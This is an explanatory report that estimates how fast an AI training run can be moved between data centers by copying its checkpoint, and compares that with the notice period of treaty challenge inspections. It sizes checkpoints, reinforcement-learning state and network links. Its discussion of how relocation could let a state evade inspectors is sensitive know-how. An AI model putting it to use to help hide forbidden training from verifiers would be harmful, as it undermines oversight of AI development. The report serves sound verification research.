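# How fast a training run can be moved between data centers, and how that compares with inspection notice

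## What does it mean to move a training run, and why does it matter for inspections?

A training run is the continuous computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces an AI model or trains an existing one further. It runs in data centers on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's tensor processors (TPUs). The largest runs use many thousands of accelerators at once. Researchers studying how governments could limit such runs by treaty often look to arms control, where outside inspectors may enter a state's sites and check what happens there. A training run is hard to inspect this way because it can be moved out of a building as data while the chips stay where they are.

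### What leaves and what stays

A current AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts step by step. At each step, the accelerators run the model on a batch of examples, measure the error and calculate which way to shift each weight to reduce it. The training algorithm then applies the shifts. It also keeps running averages for every weight to prevent one odd batch from disrupting the run. These averages, called the optimizer state, often take up more space than the weights.

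Between steps, a training run doesn't depend on the particular chips it has been using. To continue, it needs its training state: the weights, the optimizer state, the position in the data, the random seeds and the settings. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state at one moment, and for a large model it takes up terabytes. Operators save checkpoints routinely because hardware fails often in a cluster of thousands of chips, and without a checkpoint the run would have to start over. They can use the same files to resume the run in another building.

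Moving a run therefore means stopping it at one data center (the source site), copying its latest checkpoint to another (the receiving site), and resuming the run there on accelerators already in place. The source site still holds the original checkpoint until someone deletes it.

Moving the hardware by truck takes much more work. Workers would have to unplug and load thousands of chips, and the destination would need power and cooling for them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power demand of a site with 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. Several proposed safeguards would catch this kind of move. In the simplest scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and set up cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not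 leave. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, add automatic location tracking for each advanced chip. They also cite the tamper-evident seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts on nuclear material, which let its inspectors detect undeclared movement. None of these safeguards would detect a run that leaves over a fiber link, because the chips stay in place and any seals stay intact.

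The receiving site also does not have to belong to the same company or be in the same country. Governments already treat a chip's location and its user's location as separate matters. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

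### The worry about challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is one that a treaty party demands at short notice at a place where it suspects a violation. Wasil and colleagues list it as a possible form of data center inspection, alongside periodic visits and the permanent presence of inspectors, using the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the ban on those weapons, as their model. The inspected state always learns which site the inspectors want to see some time before they get in. This notice period, which treaties usually count in hours, is long enough to raise the worry that the suspected activity will have been moved before the inspectors arrive.

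How much relocation matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Wasil and colleagues distinguish between unauthorized data centers, which might be too large or networked in a forbidden way, and unauthorized training runs, which exceed an agreed amount of computation or lack a license. Moving a run does little to help a state with an unauthorized data center, because a facility that is too large stays too large after the workload has gone, and inspectors can count the hardware there. Relocation causes more difficulty for rules about training runs, because they forbid an activity, and the same racks could have been used lawfully for something else.

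Even if a training run never moved, inspectors could not detect it by looking at the outside of a rack. Wasil and colleagues think data center inspections would probably need chips with activity logs to detect unauthorized runs at all. They list two ways to evade such inspections, concealing hardware and doctoring logs, but do not list moving the run elsewhere.

### The relocation-time formula

Relocation time is the time from the decision to move a run to its first useful training step at the receiving site. "Useful" means that the step takes the run beyond the point it had already reached. As a plain sum:

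**relocation time = decision + final save + transfer + restart + preparation of the receiving site**

| Term | What it covers | Can it happen early, or alongside something else? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Someone with authority orders the move | Largely, if the people in charge have settled the conditions beforehand |
| Final save | The source site writes a last checkpoint | It can overlap with the transfer, since the first files can leave while the system writes the rest |
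| Transfer | The checkpoint crosses the link between the sites | Yes, for any older checkpoint that the operator has already copied across |
| Restart | The receiving site loads the state, starts the job and repeats any lost work | Hardly: loading needs the data to be there |
| Preparation | Free accelerators, software and training data at the receiving site | Yes, entirely |

The sum is an upper bound for given values of its terms, because it assumes that each stage waits for the one before. If preparation begins at the moment of decision and runs alongside the copying, the receiving site can start as soon as the slower of the two has finished:

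relocation time = decision + max(preparation, final save + transfer) + restart

Suppose, for illustration, that preparation takes ten hours and that saving and transfer together take four. These stages take fourteen hours if done one after another, or ten if saving and transfer happen during preparation. If the receiving site is ready before the decision to move, only the four hours of saving and transfer remain.

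A further case matters for inspection rules. Operators have ordinary reasons to keep recent checkpoints at a second site, such as protection against fire or a failed storage system. Where one is already there, the run can resume from it without any final save or transfer, and the formula shrinks to decision plus restart. The price is repeated work: whatever the source site computed after that checkpoint, the receiving site has to compute again. The restart term includes this repetition. (It leaves out the final save, so a published restart figure that already includes saving must not have the save added a second time.)

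The formula measures the time until the run is making progress again, which is longer than the time it takes to leave the source site. The operator can stop the run before inspectors reach that site, and the run is gone once the last data has been transferred. Inspectors therefore can't be sure of finding a run in progress, even if relocation takes longer than the notice period. In that case, though, the move would leave the run idle until after they arrive, and idle time on thousands of accelerators is expensive.

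### Tracking chips rather than data centers

Research on verifying AI agreements has focused mostly on the risk of hidden hardware. In the best-developed argument on the subject, Scher and Thiergart hold that it is better to track chips from the factory onward than to search for data centers. They have in mind determined states that could spend heavily on concealment.

Their main reason is distributed training, in which several data centers work on one run at the same time and synchronize their copies of the model over a network. If a forbidden run needs 100,000 H100s in one place, a verifier can concentrate on a few huge, conspicuous sites. But if the run can be split, it can use twenty sites with 5,000 chips each, which are hard to pick out. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, while a 5,000-chip site draws about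 6 megawatts. They also think a state could mask the distinctive cooling equipment. Splitting the run would make it less efficient, but a loss of, say, 30% would not deter a government that had already decided to break the agreement.

They also point out that chips are closer than data centers to what an agreement would regulate. Most data centers do work other than AI, which by the estimate they use accounted for less than 20% of the industry's power consumption in 2024, though the share has probably risen since. Some data centers run classified government networks, which any state would be reluctant to open to foreign inspectors. Chip production is also concentrated enough to monitor, since fewer than 20 fabrication plants can make the relevant chips.

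The supply chain argument holds up however training methods change. The distributed training argument rests on what Scher and Thiergart call a cursory understanding of that literature, though they do cite a real example. Google trained its Gemini models across multiple data centers, joining groups of 4,096 TPUs over its own network. Scher and Thiergart conclude that an agreement would benefit from monitoring both data center construction and chips, with chips as the more reliable of the two.

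Distributed training and relocation are both possible because a run is not tied to one building, but they use the links between sites differently. A distributed run uses many sites at once and has to exchange updates between them throughout, so the links limit how well it works. Relocation moves the run from one site to another, which requires the link only for one large copy. Scher and Thiergart favor limiting traffic between sites to prevent distributed runs, but the effect of those limits on a single transfer would have to be judged separately.

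If chip tracking gives a verifier a complete register of accelerators, the verifier knows every place where a large run could resume, which may be a short list. But the register does not record what the chips are computing, so it does not change when a run moves from one declared site to another. Scher and Thiergart treat verifying that known chips are not taking part in a large training run as a separate goal, and they consider it difficult. One method they discuss is compute accounting, in which the data center keeps a record of what its chips did and the verifier checks parts of the record by rerunning the work. The data center then has to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. Most of the mechanisms they survey still need years of research and development.

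### Where inspections stand among other methods

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, relies even less on surprise visits. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Inspections for undeclared clusters appear only in a list of 15 supplementary mechanisms, which the paper considers either very limited in scope or clearly possible to circumvent. The paper objects that a well-hidden site may never come under suspicion, and that training spread over many small clusters leaves no single place worth inspecting.

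Those objections concern finding the right building. If a run can be moved, inspectors may also go to the right building and arrive too late. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the problem depends on where the run resumes. If it resumes at a known data center, the question is whether the use of known data centers is fully accounted for. If it resumes at a secret one, the failure is not having found the hidden chips, and faster access to the original site would do little to fix that. Wasil and colleagues give inspections a larger role. Three of their ten methods are inspections (of data centers, chip factories and AI developers), and they expect the strengths of other methods to cover the weaknesses of each one.

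*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international AI agency modeled on the IAEA and places data center inspections in the fifth phase of its plan, as a long-term goal. It notes that the IAEA agreed on a model inspection agreement thirteen years after its founding, and that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War. The proposal would limit inspections to the largest clusters, where inspectors might examine randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring equipment. This limit protects trade secrets and saves effort, but it would exclude any site below the size threshold, even if a training run were moved there.

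### Does any AI agreement allow challenge inspections today?

No AI agreement in force appears to provide for inspections, based on news reports up to early December 2026, which are weaker evidence than a survey of treaty texts.

The United States and China have the closest thing to a bilateral arrangement, but it is limited. In September their presidents agreed to create an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A related mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) After the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions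 that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes that understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed in November, covers supply chain security, including the theft and smuggling of AI technology. It is therefore closer to chip tracking than to inspecting training runs.

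In the United States, the September pact between the White House and leading AI companies is voluntary, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Its signatories have since promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and an external auditor by the end of December, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. An auditor hired by a company has a different standing from an inspector sent by a rival state. Even the companies know little about each other's safety practices. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

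Some proposals are more intrusive. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that on 30 November Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, outlined possible US legislation that would place independent evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access". The notice period would matter much less because these evaluators would already be in the building when a suspicion arose. However, this would be national legislation and would give no foreign government a right of entry.

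## How much data has to move?

How much data must be sent between sites after the decision to move depends mainly on the size of the latest checkpoint. If the developer has not published that size, a reader can estimate it from the model's parameter count (the number of weights it contains), because nearly all of a checkpoint consists of a few numbers for each parameter. Settings, random seeds and the position in the data take up too little space to matter.

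### Fourteen bytes per parameter

For years, developers usually trained language models with Adam or AdamW, a variant that stores the same things. Adam's optimizer state is two running averages for every weight. One is the average of recent corrections to the weight, which shows the direction the weight has been moving. The other is the average of the squares of those corrections, which Adam uses to take smaller steps where the corrections are large or erratic.

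Operators usually run Adam in mixed precision. The accelerators do most of their arithmetic on 2-byte numbers, which is fast and saves memory, but these are too coarse to record small adjustments to the weights. In the common bf16 format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1, even if repeated thousands of times. The training software therefore keeps a second, 4-byte copy of each weight, applies the adjustments to that copy, and rounds it to get the working weight for the next step.

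| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Working weight | 2 |
| Full-precision copy of the weight | 4 |
| Running average of the corrections | 4 |
| Running average of their squares | 4 |
| **Total** | **14** |

As a formula:

**checkpoint size = parameters × (working weight + full-precision copy + number of averages × bytes per average)**

At 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint takes 14 terabytes (TB) per trillion parameters. This is toward the upper end for current methods, though some teams also keep a smoothed copy of the weights, which takes more space. Leaving out the working weights could reduce the checkpoint to 12 bytes per parameter, since the software can recover them by rounding the full-precision copy. The corrections from the latest batch (the gradients) take up memory during a step but don't need to be saved, because the next step computes new ones.

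### What newer methods save

Several recent large models use a different algorithm, Muon, for most of their weights. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, confirms that Muon keeps only one running average per parameter. Muon treats the averages for each block of weights as a matrix, which it adjusts so that the update has about the same strength in every direction. It recomputes this adjustment at each step, which takes more arithmetic but leaves nothing extra to store. With the other entries unchanged, the total falls from 14 bytes per parameter to 10.

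The saving from Muon applies to almost the whole model, though developers still use Adam for some parts. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), those parts are the tables that convert text into numbers and back, and some small sets of weights. The two tables hold about 1.8 billion of the 1.6 trillion parameters in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger model, going by the dimensions in the report. Adam's second average for these tables adds about 7 gigabytes (GB) to a checkpoint of many terabytes. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) also names Muon as the main optimizer, except for the component that decides which parts of the model handle each piece of text, because Muon made that component unstable early in training. The Kimi Team trained a trillion-parameter model with a variant of Muon (*Kimi K2*, 2025).

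Storing numbers at lower precision can save as much again, depending on which numbers shrink. During the later stages of training, DeepSeek rounds most of V4's weights to 4 bits, or half a byte, so that the finished model will run well in that format. But the optimizer still keeps 4-byte copies of the weights and applies its corrections to those. A model that needs half a byte per parameter in use can therefore still need ten or more bytes per parameter during training. Shrinking the running averages saves more. Storing them at 2 bytes each brings Adam down to 10 bytes per parameter and Muon to 8.

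### Three cases

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes K3 as the first open model (one whose weights anyone can download) to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. The table shows the accounting for K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | At 14 bytes | At 10 bytes | At 8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 22.4 TB | 16 TB | 12.8 TB |
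| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 39.2 TB | 28 TB | 22.4 TB |
| Hypothetical | 10 trillion | 140 TB | 100 TB | 80 TB |

All of these checkpoint sizes come from the formula, not from developers' reports, and the 14-byte column is an upper-range estimate. It is probably too high for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because DeepSeek used Muon for most of the weights. With 4-byte averages, DeepSeek's recipe gives 16 TB.

*Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) reports that a full K3 training checkpoint takes up around 28 TB. Feng and Bertoncini's company, Applied Compute, trains open models further for particular tasks. Its system stores 2-byte working weights, 4-byte full-precision copies and two 2-byte averages, for a total of 10 bytes per parameter, which gives 28 TB for 2.8 trillion parameters. The accounting method therefore works well when the storage formats are known, but the 14-byte assumption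 overestimates this checkpoint's size by 40%. The figure comes from Applied Compute's own run, so Moonshot's checkpoints may have been a different size when it first trained the model.

The weights that people download are much smaller. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of K3's released weights as 1.56 TB, about one eighteenth of Applied Compute's checkpoint. That fits the 4-bit format listed on Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, since 2.8 trillion parameters at half a byte each take up 1.4 TB and some parts of the model use more than 4 bits per parameter. Using the size of a released model to estimate the transfer would therefore give a figure more than ten times too small.

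However, further training does not always require the full state. Feng and Bertoncini started from K3's released weights, which come without running averages. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, reports additional training of DeepSeek's finished V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips. An operator could in principle move a run the same way, sending only the 2-byte weights, which for K3 come to 5.6 TB. The averages would then have to build up again, and the run would take a somewhat different course. This is worse than resuming exactly, but it means a determined operator could send less than the full checkpoint.

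The developers of the leading closed models do not disclose parameter counts, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for those models with any confidence. The 10 trillion case is a round number chosen to leave room above the largest open models, not an estimate of any existing system. Moonshot's largest open model grew from 1 trillion parameters to 2.8 trillion between July 2025 and July 2026. Another fifteen months at that rate would bring it to 10 trillion, though two data points are weak evidence of a trend. Alibaba has also previewed a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

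### Why the chip count hardly matters

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and K3 are mixture-of-experts models, so each piece of text passes through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters active at a time, and K3 has 104 billion of 2.8 trillion. The computation in a run depends mostly on the active parameters, while the checkpoint has to hold every parameter. A conventional model with 49 billion parameters would need roughly as much computation as DeepSeek-V4-Pro to process the same text, but its checkpoint, at 14 bytes per parameter, would be 0.7 TB instead of 22.4 TB. An agreement that limits runs by computation therefore doesn't determine how much data a run above the limit would have to move.

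The number of accelerators has even less effect on the checkpoint's size. Large runs use data parallelism, in which many copies of the model each process a different share of the batch. The system combines the corrections from all the copies and applies the same update to each, so the copies are identical at the end of the step and one is enough to resume the run. Fifty copies of a model on 100,000 accelerators therefore produce a checkpoint of the same size as five copies on 10,000.

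To save memory, operators often divide the optimizer state among the copies of the model instead of storing all of it in each. In the Muon setup that *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes, one copy computes the update for a given matrix, and all copies then collect the new weights once per step. Together, the pieces on different machines form one optimizer state. DeepSeek limits how finely it divides the state for some of V4's weights, and beyond that limit additional groups of accelerators repeat the same update. This repetition uses more computation and memory but adds no new information to a checkpoint.

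Much of the data in a cluster grows with the number of machines and the amount of text they are processing. Feng and Bertoncini divide their system's data into a part that scales with model size and a part that scales with the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The second part consists of intermediate results, which can take up more than 100 GB on a single accelerator if the software handles them inefficiently. Each training step uses up its intermediate results, so a checkpoint saved between steps can leave them out.

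This reasoning assumes that the copies synchronize at every step. Some methods for training across distant sites synchronize less often to reduce traffic, and their copies differ between synchronizations. An exact checkpoint of such a run may have to include several versions of the weights and averages, so a run already spread across many sites could have more state to move than the table shows.

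### Training data and software

The training data can take up more space than the checkpoint. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. The software stores each token as a number from a vocabulary of about 128,000, which is too many for 2 bytes, since these can distinguish only 65,536 values. With the next standard size, 4 bytes, the whole text comes to

33 trillion tokens × 4 bytes = 132 TB,

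nearly six times the upper-range checkpoint for the same model. Tighter packing would shrink it, since 17 bits per token are roughly enough, which gives about 70 TB. For Kimi K2, which trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, the 4-byte figure is 62 TB.

But a run doesn't need all of its text at once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batches contain 94.4 million tokens, or less than 400 megabytes. If we assume the run lasted 60 days, it would have used 2.2 TB of text a day. The receiving site could resume with a day's supply and get the rest while training continues, and it wouldn't need the text already used. An exact resumption requires the same text order, which the site can reproduce from the run's position in the data and the random seeds.

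Images and video are bulkier than text, and K3 accepts both, as many current models do. For illustration, 5 billion images at 100 kilobytes each would take 500 TB, and a million hours of compressed video at 1 GB per hour would take 1,000 TB. Actual collections may be much larger or smaller, and developers can reduce the volume by storing processed versions instead of the originals. Even so, a model that learns from video could easily have a dataset tens of times the size of its checkpoint.

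The program code is tiny compared with the checkpoint. Operators usually package the code and the libraries it depends on into a software image, a file from which any suitable machine can start the same environment. A 50 GB image would add about 0.2% to the 22.4 TB checkpoint. Every machine at the receiving site needs the image, but only one copy has to move between the sites.

### What reinforcement learning adds

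The calculation so far applies to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a fixed body of data. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks, the system scores its attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. The same calculation works for the weights and optimizer state, but the run also generates its own data, some of which is unfinished at any given moment.

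*DeepSeek-V4* describes a reinforcement learning system that can stop in the middle of an answer, because its developers' scheduler may take accelerators away from any job at any time to give them to a more urgent one. The system adds each token to a log for that answer as soon as the model produces it. When a run is interrupted, the system also saves the model's cache for each unfinished answer, which holds intermediate results so the model doesn't have to process that text again. When the run resumes, the model continues from the log and the cache. If a hardware fault has destroyed the cache, the system rebuilds it by running the logged tokens through the model.

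*DeepSeek-V4* explains that discarding unfinished answers and starting them again, though simpler, would bias the training data toward short answers, which are more likely to finish before an interruption. The model would then learn to write less. In a system whose calculations are exactly repeatable, regenerating each answer from the same random seed would avoid this bias, but the developers rejected that option because it repeats all the work of writing the answer.

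For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the cache is roughly 1,000 to 2,000 times the size of the log. Suppose a run has 10,000 unfinished answers averaging 100,000 tokens each, or a billion tokens in all. At 4 bytes per token, the log is 4 GB. The dimensions in the report allow a rough estimate of the cache. The model has 61 layers. About half of them store one entry of 512 numbers for every four tokens, and the others store one for every 128 tokens. That is roughly 4,000 numbers per token. At 1 or 2 bytes per number, each token takes 4 to 8 KB, and the billion tokens take 4 to 8 TB. An operator who moves only the log avoids nearly all of that transfer, but the receiving site must recompute the cache before the answers can continue.

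Many tasks, such as programming or operating software, also require a sandbox, an isolated environment on ordinary processors where the model can run commands and change files. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, one of DeepSeek's clusters manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. Each sandbox starts from a shared image and stores its own changes separately. If 200,000 sandboxes had each changed 100 MB, the changes would total 20 TB, almost as much as the checkpoint.

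DeepSeek's system also logs every sandbox command and its result. After an interruption, the training job reads the logged results instead of rerunning the commands, because some may not be safe to repeat. The sandboxes keep running while the training job is stopped, which suits a job that resumes on the same cluster. To move the job to another site, the operator would have to copy the changes made in the sandboxes, recreate them from the logs, or leave the sandboxes where they are and let the model use them over the network.

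Sandboxes start from a large library of images. kvcache-ai's *AgentENV*, the documentation of the system that ran K3's environments, reports 1.5 million images in production. AI Engineering's *Kimi K3 Technical Report Clearly explained*, a newsletter article, adds that Moonshot created more than 51 million sandboxes from them during training and evaluation. Neither figure is a size in bytes. If each image contributed 100 MB that no other image shared, the library would take 150 TB, and at 1 GB each it would take 1.5 PB. AgentENV loads images when a task needs them and keeps only recent ones on local disks, so a site can start work without the full library.

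Two further components depend on how the developer designs the run. The first is the services that the model calls during its tasks, such as search engines or compilers. These can have large indexes, but they can also answer requests from another site. The second is additional models. In V4's final training stage, DeepSeek taught it to imitate more than ten specialist models, and kept their weights in central storage until the training job needed them. Ten specialists with 1.6 trillion parameters each would take 32 TB at 2 bytes per parameter, or 8 TB at half a byte. Separate models that score the answers can add more, although DeepSeek avoided this by training V4 to judge answers itself.

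### What has to wait until the last minute

To compare transfer time with inspection notice, it helps to separate data that keeps changing until the run stops from data that an operator can copy weeks earlier. The sizes below are the examples calculated above for a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Data | Example size | When it can move |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and optimizer state | 22.4 TB at 14 bytes | Last minute |
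| Data position, seeds, settings | Negligible | Last minute |
| Log of unfinished answers | 4 GB | Last minute |
| Cache for unfinished answers | 4–8 TB | Last minute, unless the receiving site rebuilds it |
| Changes inside open sandboxes | 20 TB | Last minute, unless the receiving site rebuilds them or they stay behind |
| Tokenized text | 132 TB | Weeks ahead, or gradually after the restart |
| Images and video | 1,500 TB | Weeks ahead, or gradually after the restart |
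| Images for sandboxes | 150–1,500 TB | Weeks ahead, with later additions |
| Specialist models | 8–32 TB | As soon as their own training ends |
| Code and software image | 50 GB | Weeks ahead, with small updates |

In pre-training, the last-minute data is essentially the checkpoint. In reinforcement learning, the last-minute data in this example ranges from 22.4 TB, if the receiving site rebuilds everything it can, to about 50 TB, if the operator copies everything. The operator could also let the current answers finish before stopping, which would leave no unfinished work to move but would delay the departure until the slowest answer is done.

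Sending most of the checkpoint ahead and only the changes later would save less than it does with ordinary files. Training changes almost every weight and average at each step, so a week-old copy has few numbers in common with the current one. Many of the differences are small, though, so compression might still reduce the amount of data to send.

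## How fast can the data cross between sites?

A checkpoint crosses between data centers as ordinary files. Servers at the source site read the files from storage and send them over a fiber link, and servers at the receiving site write them to storage there. These stages run at the same time, so the slowest one sets the pace:

**transfer time = bytes to send × 8 ÷ the lowest of the read rate, the available link rate and the write rate**

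Network rates here are in bits per second, so the factor of 8 converts bytes to bits. A link of 100 gigabits per second (Gbps) carries at most 12.5 GB per second.

### What sets the speed of a link

Long-distance links use pairs of glass fibers, one for each direction. Equipment at each end sends many wavelengths of infrared light through the same fiber, each as a separate channel. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* assumes 64 channels of 800 Gbps each, or 51.2 terabits per second (Tbps) for one pair. An operator that needs more capacity can use more pairs.

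The switches or routers at each end of the fiber must match its capacity. Epoch AI puts the price of a Broadcom switch that handles 51.2 Tbps at around $20,000, and Cisco sells routers of the same capacity for connecting AI data centers. The main expense is burying the cable, which Epoch AI estimates at about $53,000 per kilometer, compared with about $6,700 per kilometer for 120 fiber pairs and their casing. A company that is already digging therefore has little reason to lay only a few pairs.

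Most links also carry other people's traffic. Internet2, a consortium that runs a network for US universities and research institutions, reports that several 400 Gbps segments of its backbone are about half full, leaving roughly 200 Gbps for new traffic. Companies with their own networks have to ration them too. Google's internal copying service, Effingo, moves more than an exabyte (a million terabytes) on a typical day. GIXtools' *Google’s scientists lift lid on Effingo at Sigcomm 2024* quotes its engineers on the competing transfers and several kinds of quota it has to handle. A Google employee put the total at 14 TB per second (about 112 Tbps), according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Effingo* (2024). More than 10,000 users share that throughput across dozens of clusters. The owner of such a network could presumably put an urgent checkpoint ahead of other traffic, but a customer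 renting part of it could not.

Security equipment on general-purpose networks can slow large transfers further, according to ESnet (2025), the US Department of Energy's research network. ESnet recommends using dedicated machines on networks built for large transfers.

### Why distance hardly slows a copy

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so a signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km. This delay matters when a run trains at several sites at once, because the sites have to exchange corrections at every step. Epoch AI's example run has 1.8 million steps. Each batch takes about 5 seconds to process, and the exchange has to finish within a quarter of a second to keep the slowdown below 5%. A bulk copy incurs the delay roughly once, because the data arrives in a steady stream after that.

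A copy also tolerates errors better than synchronized training does. Cisco, which has an interest in selling equipment for synchronized training, argues that lost data or a timing mismatch can force a training job to restart. If data is lost during a copy, the sender only has to resend the missing piece.

The stream stays steady only if the sender keeps enough data in transit. Under TCP, the standard protocol for reliable transfers, the receiver confirms what has arrived, and the sender may have only a limited amount of unconfirmed data at once. Filling a 100 Gbps link with a 150-millisecond round trip requires almost 2 GB of unconfirmed data, but the default limit on Linux servers is a few megabytes. With a 4 MB limit, one connection could send only 4 MB per round trip, or about 0.2 Gbps. Engineers fix this by raising the limit and opening many connections in parallel.

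Takahashi, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of RED-ONION*, moved a 1 TB file from storage to storage at 90 Gbps over a 100 Gbps path between Atlanta and Tokyo. At that speed, the transfer takes about a minute and a half. The same software reached 98.6 Gbps between two servers on the same switch in Atlanta, so the transfer across the Pacific was less than 10% slower. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because the Tokyo server wrote to a different kind of storage and the 90 Gbps figure comes from the fastest of up to three runs.

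Longer routes can also be slower because they often pass through more shared segments, and the segment with the least available bandwidth limits the whole transfer. *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers* (2026) describes an experiment that sent model weights between a server at Argonne National Laboratory and four US supercomputers, two of them at Argonne. The two at Argonne had the fastest transfers, and their lead over the distant ones grew with the size of the model. The paper suggests that some of the long-distance paths lacked bandwidth.

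### The links that exist

The best-documented large link belongs to a research network that Internet2 built with an unnamed company. Deaton, who heads Internet2's network services, reported in December 2025 that the network's first phase carries 57.6 Tbps over a single fiber pair between two data centers 300 km apart. The plan was to connect three more sites and add 80.8 Tbps, for a total of just over 138 Tbps along 3,400 km. By June 2026, Internet2's *Midyear Update on Building the Future of R&E Networking Together* described the network as connecting all five sites. According to slides from Internet2 (2026), it could grow to more than 300 Tbps. The 138 Tbps is the combined capacity of several links, so a transfer between two sites could use only the capacity of the path between them.

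This network is separate from the far smaller backbone that Internet2's members share. Internet2's *Delivering Strategic Value to the Federal Government* (2025) lists 1.6 Tbps of backbone capacity in service, with room for 32 Tbps more on each segment.

Microsoft's link between its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta probably has even more capacity, but the company has not said how much. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network with 120,000 miles of fiber and congestion-free traffic. Capacity cannot be calculated from fiber length alone, because it also depends on the equipment at the ends. The two sites are roughly 1,000 km apart, according to ETCentric's *Microsoft Introduces New Era of Connected AI Super Clusters*. In *Azure networking updates on security, reliability, and high availability*, Microsoft claims more than 4,000 Tbps of long-distance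 capacity across its whole cloud network, but does not say how much serves these sites.

The closest available figure for the link's speed is an outside estimate of Microsoft's plan, not a measurement. In *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025) write that Microsoft planned to connect its major AI regions at more than 300 Tbps, with room to grow beyond 10,000 Tbps. Even 1% of 300 Tbps would be 3 Tbps, so the exact value hardly matters for moving a checkpoint. Microsoft built the network partly to move work around, and *Infinite scale* says that it allows workloads to be allocated dynamically among the sites.

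Other developers probably have fast links too. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) names GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centers, though the distances between those centers are not public.

Smaller operators can rent capacity. Epoch AI treats 10 Gbps as typical for a business internet connection. Microsoft planned to offer cloud customers private 400 Gbps ports in some locations from 2026, and customers can combine several to reach multiple terabits per second. Data moving between continents has to use submarine cables. Epoch AI puts the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, at 200 Tbps.

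### Transfer times

The table gives ideal times, which assume that the link is fully available and the storage is fast enough to fill it. The sizes come from the earlier examples. The 50 TB row is the reinforcement learning case in which the operator copies every cache and sandbox.

| Data to send | 10 Gbps | 100 Gbps | 400 Gbps | 1 Tbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.4 TB (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 5.0 hours | 30 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
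| 39.2 TB (Kimi K3) | 8.7 hours | 52 minutes | 13 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 50 TB (reinforcement learning) | 11 hours | 67 minutes | 17 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 140 TB (10 trillion parameters) | 31 hours | 3.1 hours | 47 minutes | 19 minutes |

Real transfers take longer than these times. The 90% that Takahashi and colleagues reached is a best case for a single terabyte. They also cite a longer test on an ESnet testbed, where a commercial tool moved 1,000 TB over a 100 Gbps path in 28 hours and 45 minutes, averaging 77 Gbps. That volume is several times the largest checkpoint in the table, so 77% of link capacity is a reasonable rate to assume for a well-prepared transfer, and it adds about 30% to every entry. K3's checkpoint then takes 68 minutes at 100 Gbps, and the 140 TB checkpoint takes four hours. At 10 Gbps, they take 11 and 40 hours.

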